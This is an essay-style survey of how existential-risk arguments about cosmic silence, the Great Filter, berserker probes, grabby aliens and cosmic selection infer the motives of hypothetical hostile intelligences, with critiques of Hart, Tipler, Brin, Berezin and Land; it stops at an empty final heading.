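# Reasoning about the motives of hypothetical hostile intelligences in existential risk arguments

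## Cosmic silence, the Great Filter and the question of motives

Several arguments about humanity's long-run survival involve a hypothetical powerful intelligence. It may be an alien civilization, or a machine built by one, that destroys other civilizations, which would explain why astronomers find none. It may also be whatever survives a long competition between civilizations, or a machine that replaced its makers. The reasoning is similar in each case. The author supposes that the intelligence exists, infers what it would want and do, and advises people today on that basis. Nobody has observed such an intelligence, so the advice depends heavily on the inference about motives.

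Most of these arguments start from cosmic silence, the absence of any confirmed sign of intelligent life beyond Earth. The Galaxy holds roughly 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, so some people think the silence needs an explanation.

### Fermi's question

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, probably in the summer of 1950. Jones tracked down the three colleagues who had shared the table and printed their letters in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985). Edward Teller remembered that the question came out of the blue, and that everyone laughed because they understood at once that Fermi meant extraterrestrials. Herbert York remembered that Fermi estimated the probability of earthlike planets, of life on such planets, of humans given life, and of a lasting high technology, and concluded that visitors should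 have reached Earth long ago and many times over. York also recalled, less clearly, how Fermi explained why they had not: interstellar flight may be impossible, civilizations may always judge it not worth the effort, or they may not last long enough to manage it.

Gray (2016) points out in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* that none of the guests remembered Fermi doubting that extraterrestrials exist. The phrase "Fermi paradox" did not appear in print until 1977, in a paper that credited the simplest answer to the astrophysicist Michael Hart. The argument usually named after Fermi came from Hart.

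### The Hart–Tipler argument

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space now live on Earth. If such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, he argued, they would eventually have developed space travel and settled the Galaxy, as humans settled the Earth. He concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist".

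Hart argued that if spacefaring civilizations had arisen earlier in the Galaxy, they would probably have had time to reach Earth. Suppose a civilization sends expeditions to its 100 nearest stars (for the Sun, these all lie within 20 light years), and each colony later sends expeditions of its own. If the ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light and nobody pauses between trips, the frontier expands at roughly that speed and crosses most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages roughly double that time. Hart allowed 2 million years. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 times that period. If nobody has had time to arrive, the first travelling species must have taken some 5,000 periods to appear and humanity must have followed less than one period later, which Hart thought too great a coincidence.

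Hart imagined ships full of colonists. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with machines, which avoids the cost and fragility of a living crew, as Ornstein (1982) noted in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Such a machine, called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, lands on a planet or an asteroid, mines raw material, builds copies of itself and launches them towards other stars. The builders pay for a handful of probes and the rest follow "with no further expense to the original species", as Tipler put it in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Tipler allowed up to 300 million years for the probes to spread through the galaxy, using rockets no better than those of his day. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, gives a couple of million years for probes at a tenth of light speed and twenty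 million for probes at a hundredth. The differences hardly matter, because all these figures are small beside 10 billion years.

Hart argued that a taste for spiritual contemplation could explain why the inhabitants of one planet did not visit Earth in the year 600,000 BC, but could explain Fact A only if it held for every civilization in the Galaxy, at every stage of its history after it learned to travel. Bostrom likewise argues that a single expansionist civilization is enough to fill the Galaxy, however many others stay put. An explanation that blames a hostile intelligence for the silence must also account for all of the missing civilizations.

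Critics of the argument question its premises. Gray lists four assumptions: that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they settled, and that the Galaxy would stay settled for millions or billions of years. Nobody knows any of these to be true. Critics also question whether silence should surprise anyone, given how little biologists know about the odds of life beginning. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) attributes this doubt to Sandberg, Drexler and Ord.

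*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the calculation from one galaxy to the whole universe. Its model has only three inputs: how often a galaxy gives rise to a self-spreading wave of probes or something similar, how fast the wave travels, and how early the first one can start. If the waves move at a tenth of light speed and begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, roughly one launch per million galaxies is enough to have filled half the universe by now. If that is right, humanity being alone in the Galaxy is not enough to explain the silence, because an enormous number of other galaxies must have stayed quiet as well.

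### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson turned this puzzle about aliens into a question about humanity's future. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, sets out a path from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly through space:

1. the right star system
2. a reproducing molecule such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
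7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. the stage humanity has reached now
9. a "colonization explosion"

Let p₁ be the chance that a given star system passes the first step, p₂ the chance that it passes the second having passed the first, and so on. The chance of completing the whole path is p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, so the expected number of expansions among N stars is N × p. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars. Astronomers see no expansion anywhere, so N × p cannot be much more than one, and p cannot be much more than 10⁻²². The Great Filter is whatever makes p so small.

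No single step has to be close to impossible. Hanson suggests there may be eleven difficult steps: about nine in biology, one for getting the right planet around the right star, and one for a civilization like ours avoiding its own destruction. If each has a one in a hundred chance, the chance of passing all eleven is (1/100)¹¹, or 10⁻²².

Earth's history gives limited evidence about which evolutionary steps were hard. Hanson illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error. The locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so nearly every attempt fails. In the rare attempts that succeed, the third lock takes 0.20 hours on average and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. Similarly, people can only find themselves on a planet where every step needed to produce them succeeded.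 So when a step took hundreds of millions of years, we cannot tell from that duration whether it was hard or extremely hard.

This leaves open whether the improbable step is behind humanity or ahead of it. Bostrom's candidates for a step in the past include the origin of life and the appearance of complex cells, which took about 1.8 billion years after simple cells and, as far as anyone knows, happened only once. If the filter is in the past, humanity is a rare accident and the silence is no cause for alarm. If the past steps were easy, almost every civilization that reaches humanity's present stage must fail to get much further. Evidence that life evolves easily is therefore a bad sign for humanity's future. Bostrom hopes Mars is sterile, because life that arose there independently would rule out the origin of life as the improbable step and make a filter ahead more likely. Fossils of something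 like a vertebrate would be much worse news, because they would rule out more of the past candidates.

A filter that lies ahead also has to be extraordinarily severe. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion civilizations have reached humanity's stage. If 99% of them then fail, ten million would remain for us to see. If only one in a million gets through, there would still be a thousand. The expected number of survivors falls to one only when 999,999,999 in every billion fail. Hanson makes the same point about nuclear war and ecological disaster. Even if just one world in a million escaped them, most of the filter would still need another explanation, since a factor of 10⁶ falls far short of 10²². Two years earlier, in the mailing-list message *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) had put humanity's chance of ever starting an expansion at 1 in 10²⁰ if the filter lies ahead.

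Ordinary disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes make poor filters because, as Bostrom says, some civilizations would escape them by luck and could go on to fill the Galaxy. He thinks the likelier candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always ruins its discoverer. Another candidate is an agent, which could look for the survivors that an accident would have missed. The usual example is the berserker, a self-replicating machine that seeks out and destroys life or civilizations.

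### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he distinguishes such risks from disasters that humanity could recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if the population survived. Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humanity, which matters if a machine replaces its makers, because the machine might itself count as such life.

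A filter ahead of us need not be a disaster in the ordinary sense. If interstellar travel turns out to be impossible, then on Hanson's reading humanity has good chances of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system at any speed. We cannot tell from the silent sky alone which of these futures to expect. Arguments about hostile intelligences add a specific cause of failure, an agent that acts for reasons.

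### Malice, fear and indifference

A hostile intelligence is an agent able and disposed to destroy or subdue humanity, whatever its reasons. Those reasons can include final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake, or instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else.

A malicious intelligence has the destruction of others as a final goal. Hanson considers probes that search for other life to destroy it, but he finds it hard to see why they would not also settle the systems they visited, since this would give them more probes and deny resources to competitors. A malicious machine does not need a malicious builder. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes how probes sent as peaceful scouts might accumulate copying errors over immense periods, until some of their descendants destroyed worlds.

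An agent that attacks out of fear may have nothing against its victim and might well prefer peace. It attacks because it cannot rule out that the other side will attack first or grow strong enough to do so later. Destruction is then instrumental to survival. The dark forest argument takes this motive to its limit, holding that civilizations unsure of each other's intentions should hide and should destroy any others they find.

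An indifferent agent has no goal concerning humanity, and the harm it does is a by-product. In Kipping's model, self-copying probes spread through "indifferent, machine-like expansion", unlike biological settlers, who would look for inviting worlds. He assumes only that the regions the probes transform stop producing observers. Centauri Dreams compares such probes, which might convert whole planets into computing material, to developers who build apartment houses without considering the small animals on the site. Hanson similarly expects that humanity, if it expands, would overpower any less developed life in its way, so by this definition our descendants could be a hostile intelligence to others.

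These distinctions matter in practice. Reassurance might work on a frightened agent if it could be made credible, but it would be useless against a malicious one. An indifferent agent might leave humanity alone if doing so required no sacrifice, or it might never notice that humanity existed.

### Five steps from an unseen intelligence to a decision

For all their differences, the arguments share a form:

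1. Origin: the author proposes where the intelligence comes from, whether evolution on another planet, a machine that outlived its builders, or a laboratory on Earth.
2. Motive: the author assigns it goals, by analogy with humans, by appeal to natural selection, or by asking what nearly any agent would need.
3. Strategy: given those goals and the agent's circumstances, the author derives what it would do, such as hide, spread, wait or strike.
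4. Check: the author compares that behaviour with observation, which in practice means the silent sky and the fact that life on Earth is still here.
5. Decision: the author recommends something that people should do, or stop doing.

The claim that humanity should stay silent because someone may be listening dates back at least to 1971. Gray quotes a passage from that year's Project Cyclops report, a NASA design study for a system to detect extraterrestrial life, that discusses radio silence as a form of protection. In the simplest version of the claim, the threat is a civilization on one of the Galaxy's many older planets, with receivers and weapons far beyond anything on Earth. Its motive is fear of rivals, and its strategy is to listen for newcomers and destroy them while they are still weak. A supporter can point out that radio telescopes have so far picked up nothing, as would be expected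 in a galaxy where civilizations that transmit are destroyed and the rest keep quiet. The resulting decision is to refrain from active signalling, which means deliberately sending messages to possible extraterrestrial civilizations.

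## The filter as an agent that destroys civilizations

Most candidates for the Great Filter are events or obstacles, such as a nuclear war or an unlikely step in evolution. Some authors have instead proposed that the filter is an agent that destroys civilizations. Much of their work goes back to a dispute in the early 1980s over Tipler's self-copying probes.

### Tipler's probes and the reply of Sagan and Newman

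Tipler took the absence of such probes from the solar system as evidence that no other intelligent species exists. His argument relies on exponential growth. If each probe builds two copies of itself, one launch produces about 137 billion probes in the thirty-seventh generation, more than one for every star in the Galaxy.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that other civilizations could work this out too. As Berezin summarizes their argument in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018), an intelligent species would see where uncontrolled growth leads, abstain from it, and try to destroy any other life that did not accept the same limits. The absence of probes would then be a sign that the Galaxy's civilizations are prudent.

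Restraint alone cannot support this reply, because by Hart's argument every civilization would have to practise it. Suppression is more promising, because a single capable enforcer could stop the civilizations that fail to restrain themselves.

Policing a galaxy is hard. The enforcer has to catch a runaway probe early, because twenty rounds of doubling turn one probe into over a million, so it must keep watch in a very large number of star systems. An enforcer that builds its stations one at a time may arrive too late, and one that lets the stations copy themselves runs the risk it set out to prevent. Tipler's question also applies to the enforcer, since a watch over the whole Galaxy should include a station near the Sun. A defender of Sagan and Newman could answer that a small, quiet station is much easier to overlook than a swarm of probes mining the asteroids. That may be so, but the theory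 then depends on machines that nobody would expect to notice.

Such an enforcer would be hostile to any species that wanted to expand, although its motive is protective. It would attack when the species released a replicator, and it would have no particular reason to care about radio broadcasts.

### Brin's deadly probes

Also in 1983, the astronomer and novelist David Brin reviewed the explanations for cosmic silence in *The Great Silence*. One was that deadly self-copying probes exist. Fred Saberhagen had been writing science fiction about this idea since 1963. His berserkers are war machines that outlived both sides of an ancient war and keep destroying whatever life they find.

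Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, describes two ways such a machine could come about. In one, the builders wanted a weapon. They must then have been among the first technological civilizations in the Galaxy, since latecomers would have found other civilizations' probes already in place. Ćirković cites calculations by Charles Lineweaver that Earth-like planets began to form more than 9 billion years ago. Even if evolution took as long on those planets as it did on Earth, the first builders could have been at work while the Earth was forming.

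The alternative is an accidental copying error in a peaceful probe. Most such errors would break the probe. But an error that left the copying machinery intact and changed how the probe treated inhabited planets would spread with the copies. Whether the cause is design or accident, the machine then multiplies as Tipler's probes do.

Ćirković also gives two possible triggers. The machines might home in on coherent radio emission, the kind transmitters produce, because it reveals a young civilization. Or they might sweep the Galaxy system by system, whether or not they detect radio signals. A radio-triggered machine that waits 50 light years away and travels at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 550 years after the first detectable broadcast. The signal would take 50 years to reach it, and the trip would take 500. A sweeping machine might arrive before a civilization had developed any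 technology, but it is hard to explain why such machines haven't already destroyed life on Earth, since they have had billions of years to find it.

A machine could also lie in wait. In Arthur C. Clarke's story *The Sentinel* (1951), visitors have left a device on the Moon, where only a species with spaceflight could disturb it. The builders of a berserker could likewise choose how advanced its victims must be by placing it on a moon, at the edge of the planetary system or at the next star.

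According to Ćirković, the makers have either vanished or gone into hiding. The civilization nearest to a newly launched berserker is the one that launched it, so its builders would be the first to die if its instructions made no exception for them or if copying errors deleted the exception. They might equally have died out for an unrelated reason while the machines carried on. An accidental origin also weakens Hanson's question about why destroyers would not settle the systems they visit, since a faulty machine may not follow a sensible plan.

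Brin thought the hypothesis fitted the facts uncomfortably well. "It need only happen once", he wrote, for the Galaxy to settle into this condition. Under this hypothesis, nobody hears alien radio traffic "because all were killed shortly after discovering radio". Ćirković reports that Brin counted it as one of only two hypotheses that agree with observation and satisfy non-exclusivity, a preference for explanations with few independent causes.

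An example with invented numbers shows why this preference is reasonable. Suppose each of a thousand civilizations has a 99% chance of destroying itself. The chance that all do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so independent self-destruction is a poor explanation for complete silence. Suppose instead that each has a 1% chance of releasing a deadly replicator. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%.

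That second figure covers only the launch. The machines must also work, reach the whole Galaxy and keep killing for billions of years. Copying errors are a problem for the hypothesis because, if they can turn scouts into killers, they can also make killers harmless, and over enough generations one would expect both. Ćirković accepts that malfunctioning probes might leave pockets of old inhabited worlds alone.

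A common cause need not be an agent, either. The astrophysicist James Annis suggested that gamma-ray bursts, extremely powerful explosions in space, could set life back across much of the Galaxy at once. Ćirković prefers this kind of explanation to berserker probes because scientists understand how it might work. If such disasters have held life back everywhere and are now becoming less frequent, many civilizations may be emerging at about the same time as humanity, whereas the probes would have left hardly anyone for a search to find.

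### "First in, last out"

In Berezin's own proposal, civilizations are still destroyed, but not out of hostility. He defines life broadly enough to include biological organisms, rogue AIs and planet-sized minds. It must consume energy, adapt, grow and reproduce, but it need not be intelligent. Life that stops growing before it leaves its planet still counts as life, but astronomers elsewhere will never detect it, so it has no bearing on the silence. He concludes that all the life that does have a bearing on the silence has a strong incentive to expand.

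As in Hart's calculation, the first species to set out would normally fill the Galaxy long before a second was ready. Berezin suggests that it "necessarily eradicates all competition to fuel its own expansion". He imagines this destruction as unintentional. The expanding species most likely would not notice what it was destroying, and even if its members tried to be careful, their probes might still destroy other civilizations.

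On Berezin's theory, humanity's survival means that no expander has come this way and that humans are the first to reach this stage. He explains this with the anthropic principle, that observers can only find themselves where observers have been able to survive. The future destroyer in his theory is therefore us, or machines we build. This is why he calls the future he predicts for humanity "even worse than extinction".

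The anthropic principle explains why we do not live in a region that somebody else has already overrun, but not why any region was still free so late. Ćirković reports Lineweaver's calculations that Earth-like planets in the Galaxy have a median age of 6.4 billion years, about 1.9 billion years more than the Earth's. If expanding life arose easily, one of those older planets should have produced the first expander, and humans would never have evolved. So the proposal works best if civilizations are very rare, but then their rarity already explains the silence, whatever the first expander would do to the others.

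Berezin deliberately says little about motive. He writes that one rogue AI could fill a supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself, and that there is no use asking why it would: "All that matters is that it can." This does not follow for a single agent, since agents don't do most of what they could. His better argument relies on there being many agents. He compares the situation to the tragedy of the commons, in which many users share a resource and one greedy user is enough to ruin it. If thousands of groups within a civilization can each launch a probe, whether one is launched depends on the least cautious group.

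The argument is much weaker for a civilization that keeps launches under central control. Berezin doubts that control would last, because he thinks forces such as free-market capitalism can produce outcomes that no individual wants and are harder to resist than Sagan believed. That might be true of humans, but applying it to every possible species, regardless of its moral or political progress, is a large generalization from one example.

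### Civilizations that end themselves

The agent might also come from inside the civilization. Some members could decide that life involves too much suffering and deliberately end it for everyone. This becomes a serious risk once technology allows a few people with that belief to act on it.

The belief already exists on Earth. Moynihan's *Cosmic Fichteanism vs Cosmic Sadism* credits the Marquis de Sade with the first explicit claim, in the 1790s, that the total extinction of humanity would be desirable. Sade argued that it would do Nature a service. About two decades later, Arthur Schopenhauer called our world the worst of all possible worlds and observed that humanity would die out if everyone adopted his ascetic principles. A small present-day movement, efilism (from "life" spelled backwards), holds that all sentient life should end because of the suffering in it.

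Deliberate attempts are more likely than accidents to cause extinction, because people who want it can try repeatedly and plan for the things that usually allow survivors. They could succeed even if microbes survived. Bacteria took around 3 billion years to evolve into humans, and the Earth has perhaps 1 billion years before the Sun boils the oceans, so a bad enough setback would be permanent. The belief that extinction is desirable might also spread as societies develop, because moral concern tends to widen, and a person who counts farmed and wild animals sees far more suffering than one who counts only humans.

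This explanation of the silence has the same problem as all explanations based on self-destruction. Ćirković points out that social and political developments on separate planets are unlikely to be correlated. One answer is that evolution is cruel everywhere, so the motive would arise everywhere. But the attempt would also have to succeed almost everywhere, and soon, because a group on one planet cannot easily destroy a civilization that has spread to several stars. If the dangerous period lasts a thousand years and only one civilization in a billion survives it, the chance of extinction would have to be about 87% in every century.

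A civilization could try to protect itself by controlling what its members think and which technologies they can use. Such a tyranny might never expand, and so be silent too. Ćirković lists permanent totalitarianism as a separate explanation for the silence, and notes that a civilization might slip into it to avoid destroying itself. But again, for this to explain the silence, practically every such tyranny would have to last and stay at home. Ćirković thinks some might well expand aggressively, perhaps by releasing deadly probes.

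Someone who wants to end all suffering also has reason to care about suffering on other planets, and killing everyone at home would leave nobody to end it there. A group that followed this belief consistently might delay its own extinction and, out of compassion, build a berserker, a machine that searches for life and destroys it. This would explain the silence better than many civilizations killing themselves separately, because one successful group could be enough to silence the whole Galaxy.

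### Land's "Exterminator" and Moynihan's objection

The British philosopher Nick Land described the Great Filter itself as a predator in "Exterminator", an essay in his book *Phyl-Undhu* (2014), which also contains a horror novella about the filter. Moynihan quotes Land calling the filter a "hunter that drives to extinction" and the "archetype of horroristic ontology". Horrorism is Land's word for using horror to approach what humans cannot understand.

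Land had used the image a year earlier on his blog, Xenosystems, in *Abstract Horror (Note-1)* (2013). He begins with Bostrom's argument that signs of abundant life would be bad news, and concludes that "A galaxy teeming with life is a horror story." He writes that every discovery of a planet around another star makes the filter darker. This overstates the evidence, because a new planet counts against the idea that suitable planets are rare but gives very little evidence about how hard it is for life to begin on one.

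Land admits that nobody knows what a late filter would be. It might lie in our genes, in ecology, in undiscovered laws of technological development or in the space between the stars. None of these is an agent, yet by the end of the post Land describes the filter as "a shapeless, predatory thing" that humanity can expect to meet soon.

Land writes like this for a philosophical reason. He objects to philosophers who project human ideas of order onto an indifferent universe, as Le explains in *Philosophy's Dark Heir*, and he turned to horror fiction to point at what human concepts cannot capture. The film monsters he admires, such as the alien in *The Thing*, borrow the shape of their prey, so the audience sees how they hunt but never what they are. The filter suits this treatment because people know it only by its supposed effects. In the novella, a character lecturing on the filter can say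 only that it "efficiently exterminates all advanced civilizations". The character later recalls a theory that whole cultures disappear into simulated worlds, in which case nothing attacks them and their people have just stopped paying attention to the universe outside.

Le identifies Land's exterminator with artificial intelligence, but a line he quotes from Land's essay suggests otherwise. Land writes that the first experience of any true AI, friendly or unfriendly, would be horror at its "intellectual encounter with the Great Filter". If an AI can discover the filter and be horrified by it, the two are presumably different. Land seems to have meant something that threatens machines as well as people.

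Moynihan objects that Land projects human terror onto nature and then treats it as a discovery about nature. For most of Western history, he argues, people assumed that the universe was just, so nothing of value could disappear for good. When that belief collapsed, Sade reversed it and claimed that nature wants destruction, though he could have concluded that nature has no moral character. Moynihan thinks Land makes the same mistake. Horror exists in minds, and nobody has independent evidence of it in the wider cosmos, but Land makes it a basic feature of reality and then turns it into a murderer. Moynihan compares this to the old practice of putting animals and objects on trial, citing rats charged in a church court at Autun in 1522 with eating barley.

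He also suspects that people find the picture comforting, because if a hunter is certain to catch us, nobody is to blame for failing to prevent it.

The core of this objection seems right. Hanson's filter is the product of a series of probabilities, which can be small without any agent making it so. Similarly, everyone born in 1850 is dead, but the hooded figure with a scythe that painters use to represent death didn't kill them. The objection does not apply to Brin, however, because a self-copying weapon would be a physical machine, and the history of morbid ideas since Sade has no bearing on whether somebody built one. Land has a partial defence too. Moynihan also quotes his phrase "mythological expression in the hunter", which suggests that Land knew he was writing myth.

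### When a filter contains an agent

A filter that contains an agent differs from one that a writer merely describes as an agent in having a physical carrier, a goal, and behaviour that could have been different.

The carrier is whatever does the killing, and it must have a physical location. An astronomer could in principle find a dead berserker in the asteroid belt, but not Land's hunter, because the hunter stands for every possible cause of failure at once. Having a carrier is not enough to make the filter an agent, since a gamma-ray burst has one too.

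A goal is harder to establish in something that nobody has observed. The best sign of one would be changing behaviour to reach the same result when circumstances change. If a civilization moved its transmitters to another planet, a machine that homes in on radio would change course, whereas a gamma-ray burst irradiates inhabited and empty worlds alike. The goal need not be destruction, since Berezin's expander wants to grow and the Sagan–Newman enforcer wants to stop others from growing without limit.

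Behaviour that could have been otherwise depends on what the agent knows or on what others do. This condition matters most for anyone deciding what to do about the threat. Silence might save a civilization from a machine that listens for radio, and not building replicators might satisfy an enforcer. Neither would help against a machine that sweeps every system regardless, and only its builders could have changed the outcome. In Berezin's theory, humans are the builders. He thinks individual choices make no difference to the result, which would make the first expander closer to a natural process, even though agents carry it out.

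A filter can also contain many agents without acting as a single agent. If a billion civilizations each fell to a different group that wanted to end suffering, the groups would have similar motives but no common plan, and persuading one of them would save only one civilization. If the filter instead consisted of berserkers descended from a single launch, nearly all of it would trace back to one design, and a weakness in that design might protect everyone.

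Land's image does not distinguish between these cases. A reader who takes it literally might decide that humanity should keep quiet, because prey hide from hunters. Keeping quiet is reasonable if the filter is a machine that listens for radio, but it would not prevent a war or an engineered pandemic.

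## Which intelligences would survive cosmic selection

Berserkers and enforcers are specific hypothetical agents. Some authors argue more generally that danger and competition would eliminate most kinds of civilization over billions of years, and that any survivors must have a particular character. These authors disagree widely about what that character would be.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson quotes two optimistic versions of the selection argument. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilizations that give up material growth survive the limits of their own planetary systems, so the Galaxy fills with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Sagan and Newman argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves soon after they invent weapons that can do so, which leaves the Galaxy to those least interested in conquest. Hanson also argued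 from selection, but concluded that the winners would be whoever cared most about reaching the next star first.

### Survivorship and natural selection

Survivorship changes a group only by removing members. Suppose the Galaxy has 900 reckless civilizations and 100 careful ones, and that 99% of the reckless and 10% of the careful destroy themselves. Nine reckless and 90 careful civilizations remain, so the typical survivor is careful. But there are fewer careful civilizations than before, and none has become more careful.

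Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and different rates of spread, and it can turn a rare trait into the most common one. Suppose one colony in a thousand founds three new colonies in each generation while the rest found two, and daughter colonies behave like their parents. After 20 generations, the faster-spreading kind makes up 77% of the newest colonies. If small changes in behaviour keep arising, selection can also push a trait well beyond anything in the original population.

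Papagiannis called his process natural selection, but a civilization that stays in its own planetary system founds no others to inherit its restraint. His argument, like Sagan and Newman's, is about survivorship. Both arguments also infer too much about character from survival. A society might avoid destroying itself because one empire conquered all the others, or because it has very effective police, and neither would make it peaceful toward other civilizations.

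A civilization that spreads from star to star can undergo natural selection as a unit if its colonies differ and pass on their differences, whereas one that stays on a single planet can only last or die out. The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts Hanson's short hops, which give evolutionary pressure many generations to work, with long-range launches, which involve few. Crossing 100,000 light years in hops of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations, while ships launched directly to their final destinations need only one.

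Coordination can also prevent selection. Hanson (2008) argues that the character of future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. A government that kept every colony to a common plan would leave little variation for selection to act on. But keeping control would be hard, since a colony 1,000 light years away could not get an answer from home in less than 2,000 years. Machines that copied their goals exactly and checked each copy for errors might stay uniform without any contact.

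### A race at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson assumes the conditions for selection. Settlers send out "seeds", each of which lands at an "oasis" such as a star, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. The colonists' values vary or can change, and each colony is free to follow its own strategy. The first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, because nobody could easily enforce a claim to an empty star against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

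A colony that waits longer can build more seeds. If it launches N seeds and one in A survives the flight, it founds G = N/A new colonies on average. A rises with the distance flown. If G is greater than 1 at the front, a colony there could launch its seeds a little sooner or send them a little further and still replace itself. The descendants of colonies that did so would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until G = 1, when on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another.

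For example, a colony might wait until it can launch a million seeds, each with a one in a thousand chance of surviving. It would found about a thousand colonies, but a rival that left as soon as it had a thousand seeds would get ahead of it. Tougher seeds are also an advantage in this race. If the danger per light year is constant, Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million seeds that are twice as hard to destroy.

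Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers use whatever supports fast growth and move on. Those who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences hurry to catch up and have little interest in building a lasting civilization. A few areas escape altogether, and Hanson suggests the solar system could be one.

The argument is much stronger for the front than for the region behind it, which eventually makes up most of the settled volume. Slower settlers with different preferences could follow the first wave and use what it left. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half as much space (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Hanson lists these slower waves as perhaps the most serious omission from his model.

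Winning the race is also weak evidence of what the winners ultimately want. A species that hoped to fill the Galaxy with happy people might send its first ships as fast as one that wanted only to grow, then turn to its real purpose once the territory was secure. But some of its colonies might keep postponing that purpose, and if values can change and nobody enforces the plan, those colonies would lead the next stage of the race.

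### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, modelled expansion across the universe as a whole. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and keeps that space until it meets another grabby civilization. Nobody else can start a grabby civilization inside its territory. The model assumes that the chance of one having started in a given region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, as long as no other has already arrived. It has three parameters:

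- The power n reflects how many difficult steps lead from dead matter to a grabby civilization. The estimate comes from the history of life on Earth.
- The timescale k determines how common such civilizations are. The estimate comes from the date at which humanity appeared.
- The speed s is how fast they expand. The estimate comes from the fact that astronomers do not see any.

The power law comes from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. A step is hard if it would normally take much longer than the time available. The chance of completing one such step is roughly proportional to the time T, and the chance of completing n of them in order is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance of success by 64. Cancer researchers use the same model, because a human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

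Hanson and colleagues estimate n using the same statistical effect as in Hanson's lock-picking example. On a planet where all the hard steps succeed in time, each step and the time left over after the last one take equal shares of the window on average. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years, so each share should be about 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which gives n = 3.9. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives n = 12.5. After considering further corrections, they use 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

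This power law makes humanity look very early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer. If n is 6, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as Earth has 100⁶, or a trillion, times the chance of producing advanced life. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if planets last no more than 10 billion years, humanity is in roughly the earliest tenth of advanced life when n is 6.

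The existence of grabby civilizations would explain this. If they will soon fill the universe, a civilization that starts independently has to start before they arrive, however long its star would have lasted. Humanity's date is then fairly ordinary among civilizations that start independently. Hanson and colleagues treat it as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin, which lets them estimate k. They argue that this works even if our descendants never expand, just as you could estimate a strange planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump, without jumping.

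Hanson and colleagues infer from the absence of visible aliens that expanding civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light, because slower ones would be visible for longer before they arrived. Suppose a civilization begins a billion light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years and its frontier arrives only 111 million years later. At 10% of the speed of light, it would be visible for 9 billion years before it arrived.

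On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If n is 6 and they expand at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated waiting times runs from 0.49 to 2.2 billion years. If n is 12 and they expand at three-quarters of the speed of light, it runs from 0.19 to 0.88 billion years. These times assume that our descendants expand too, and a meeting would take longer if they stayed at home.

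Suppose the model also includes R quiet civilizations for every one that becomes grabby. With n = 6, R must be above ten thousand for us to expect even one other civilization in our galaxy's entire past. To expect one to be active there now, R must be above ten million, even if quiet civilizations last a million years on average. At that ratio, humanity's chance of becoming grabby is below one in ten million. So a person who expects hidden listeners nearby should, on this model, be pessimistic about our chances of spreading through space.

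Selection plays a smaller part in this model than in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Grabby civilizations expand by definition. To make the definition plausible, Hanson and colleagues point out that species, cultures and organizations on Earth tend to spread into empty territory when they can, and that "individual motives are mostly irrelevant" to such selection effects. They concede that the chance of any one civilization taking this path may be tiny, but argue that a few exceptions could affect most of the universe. They leave open whether two grabby civilizations would fight when they met or keep a peaceful border.

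### Why we are not grabby ourselves

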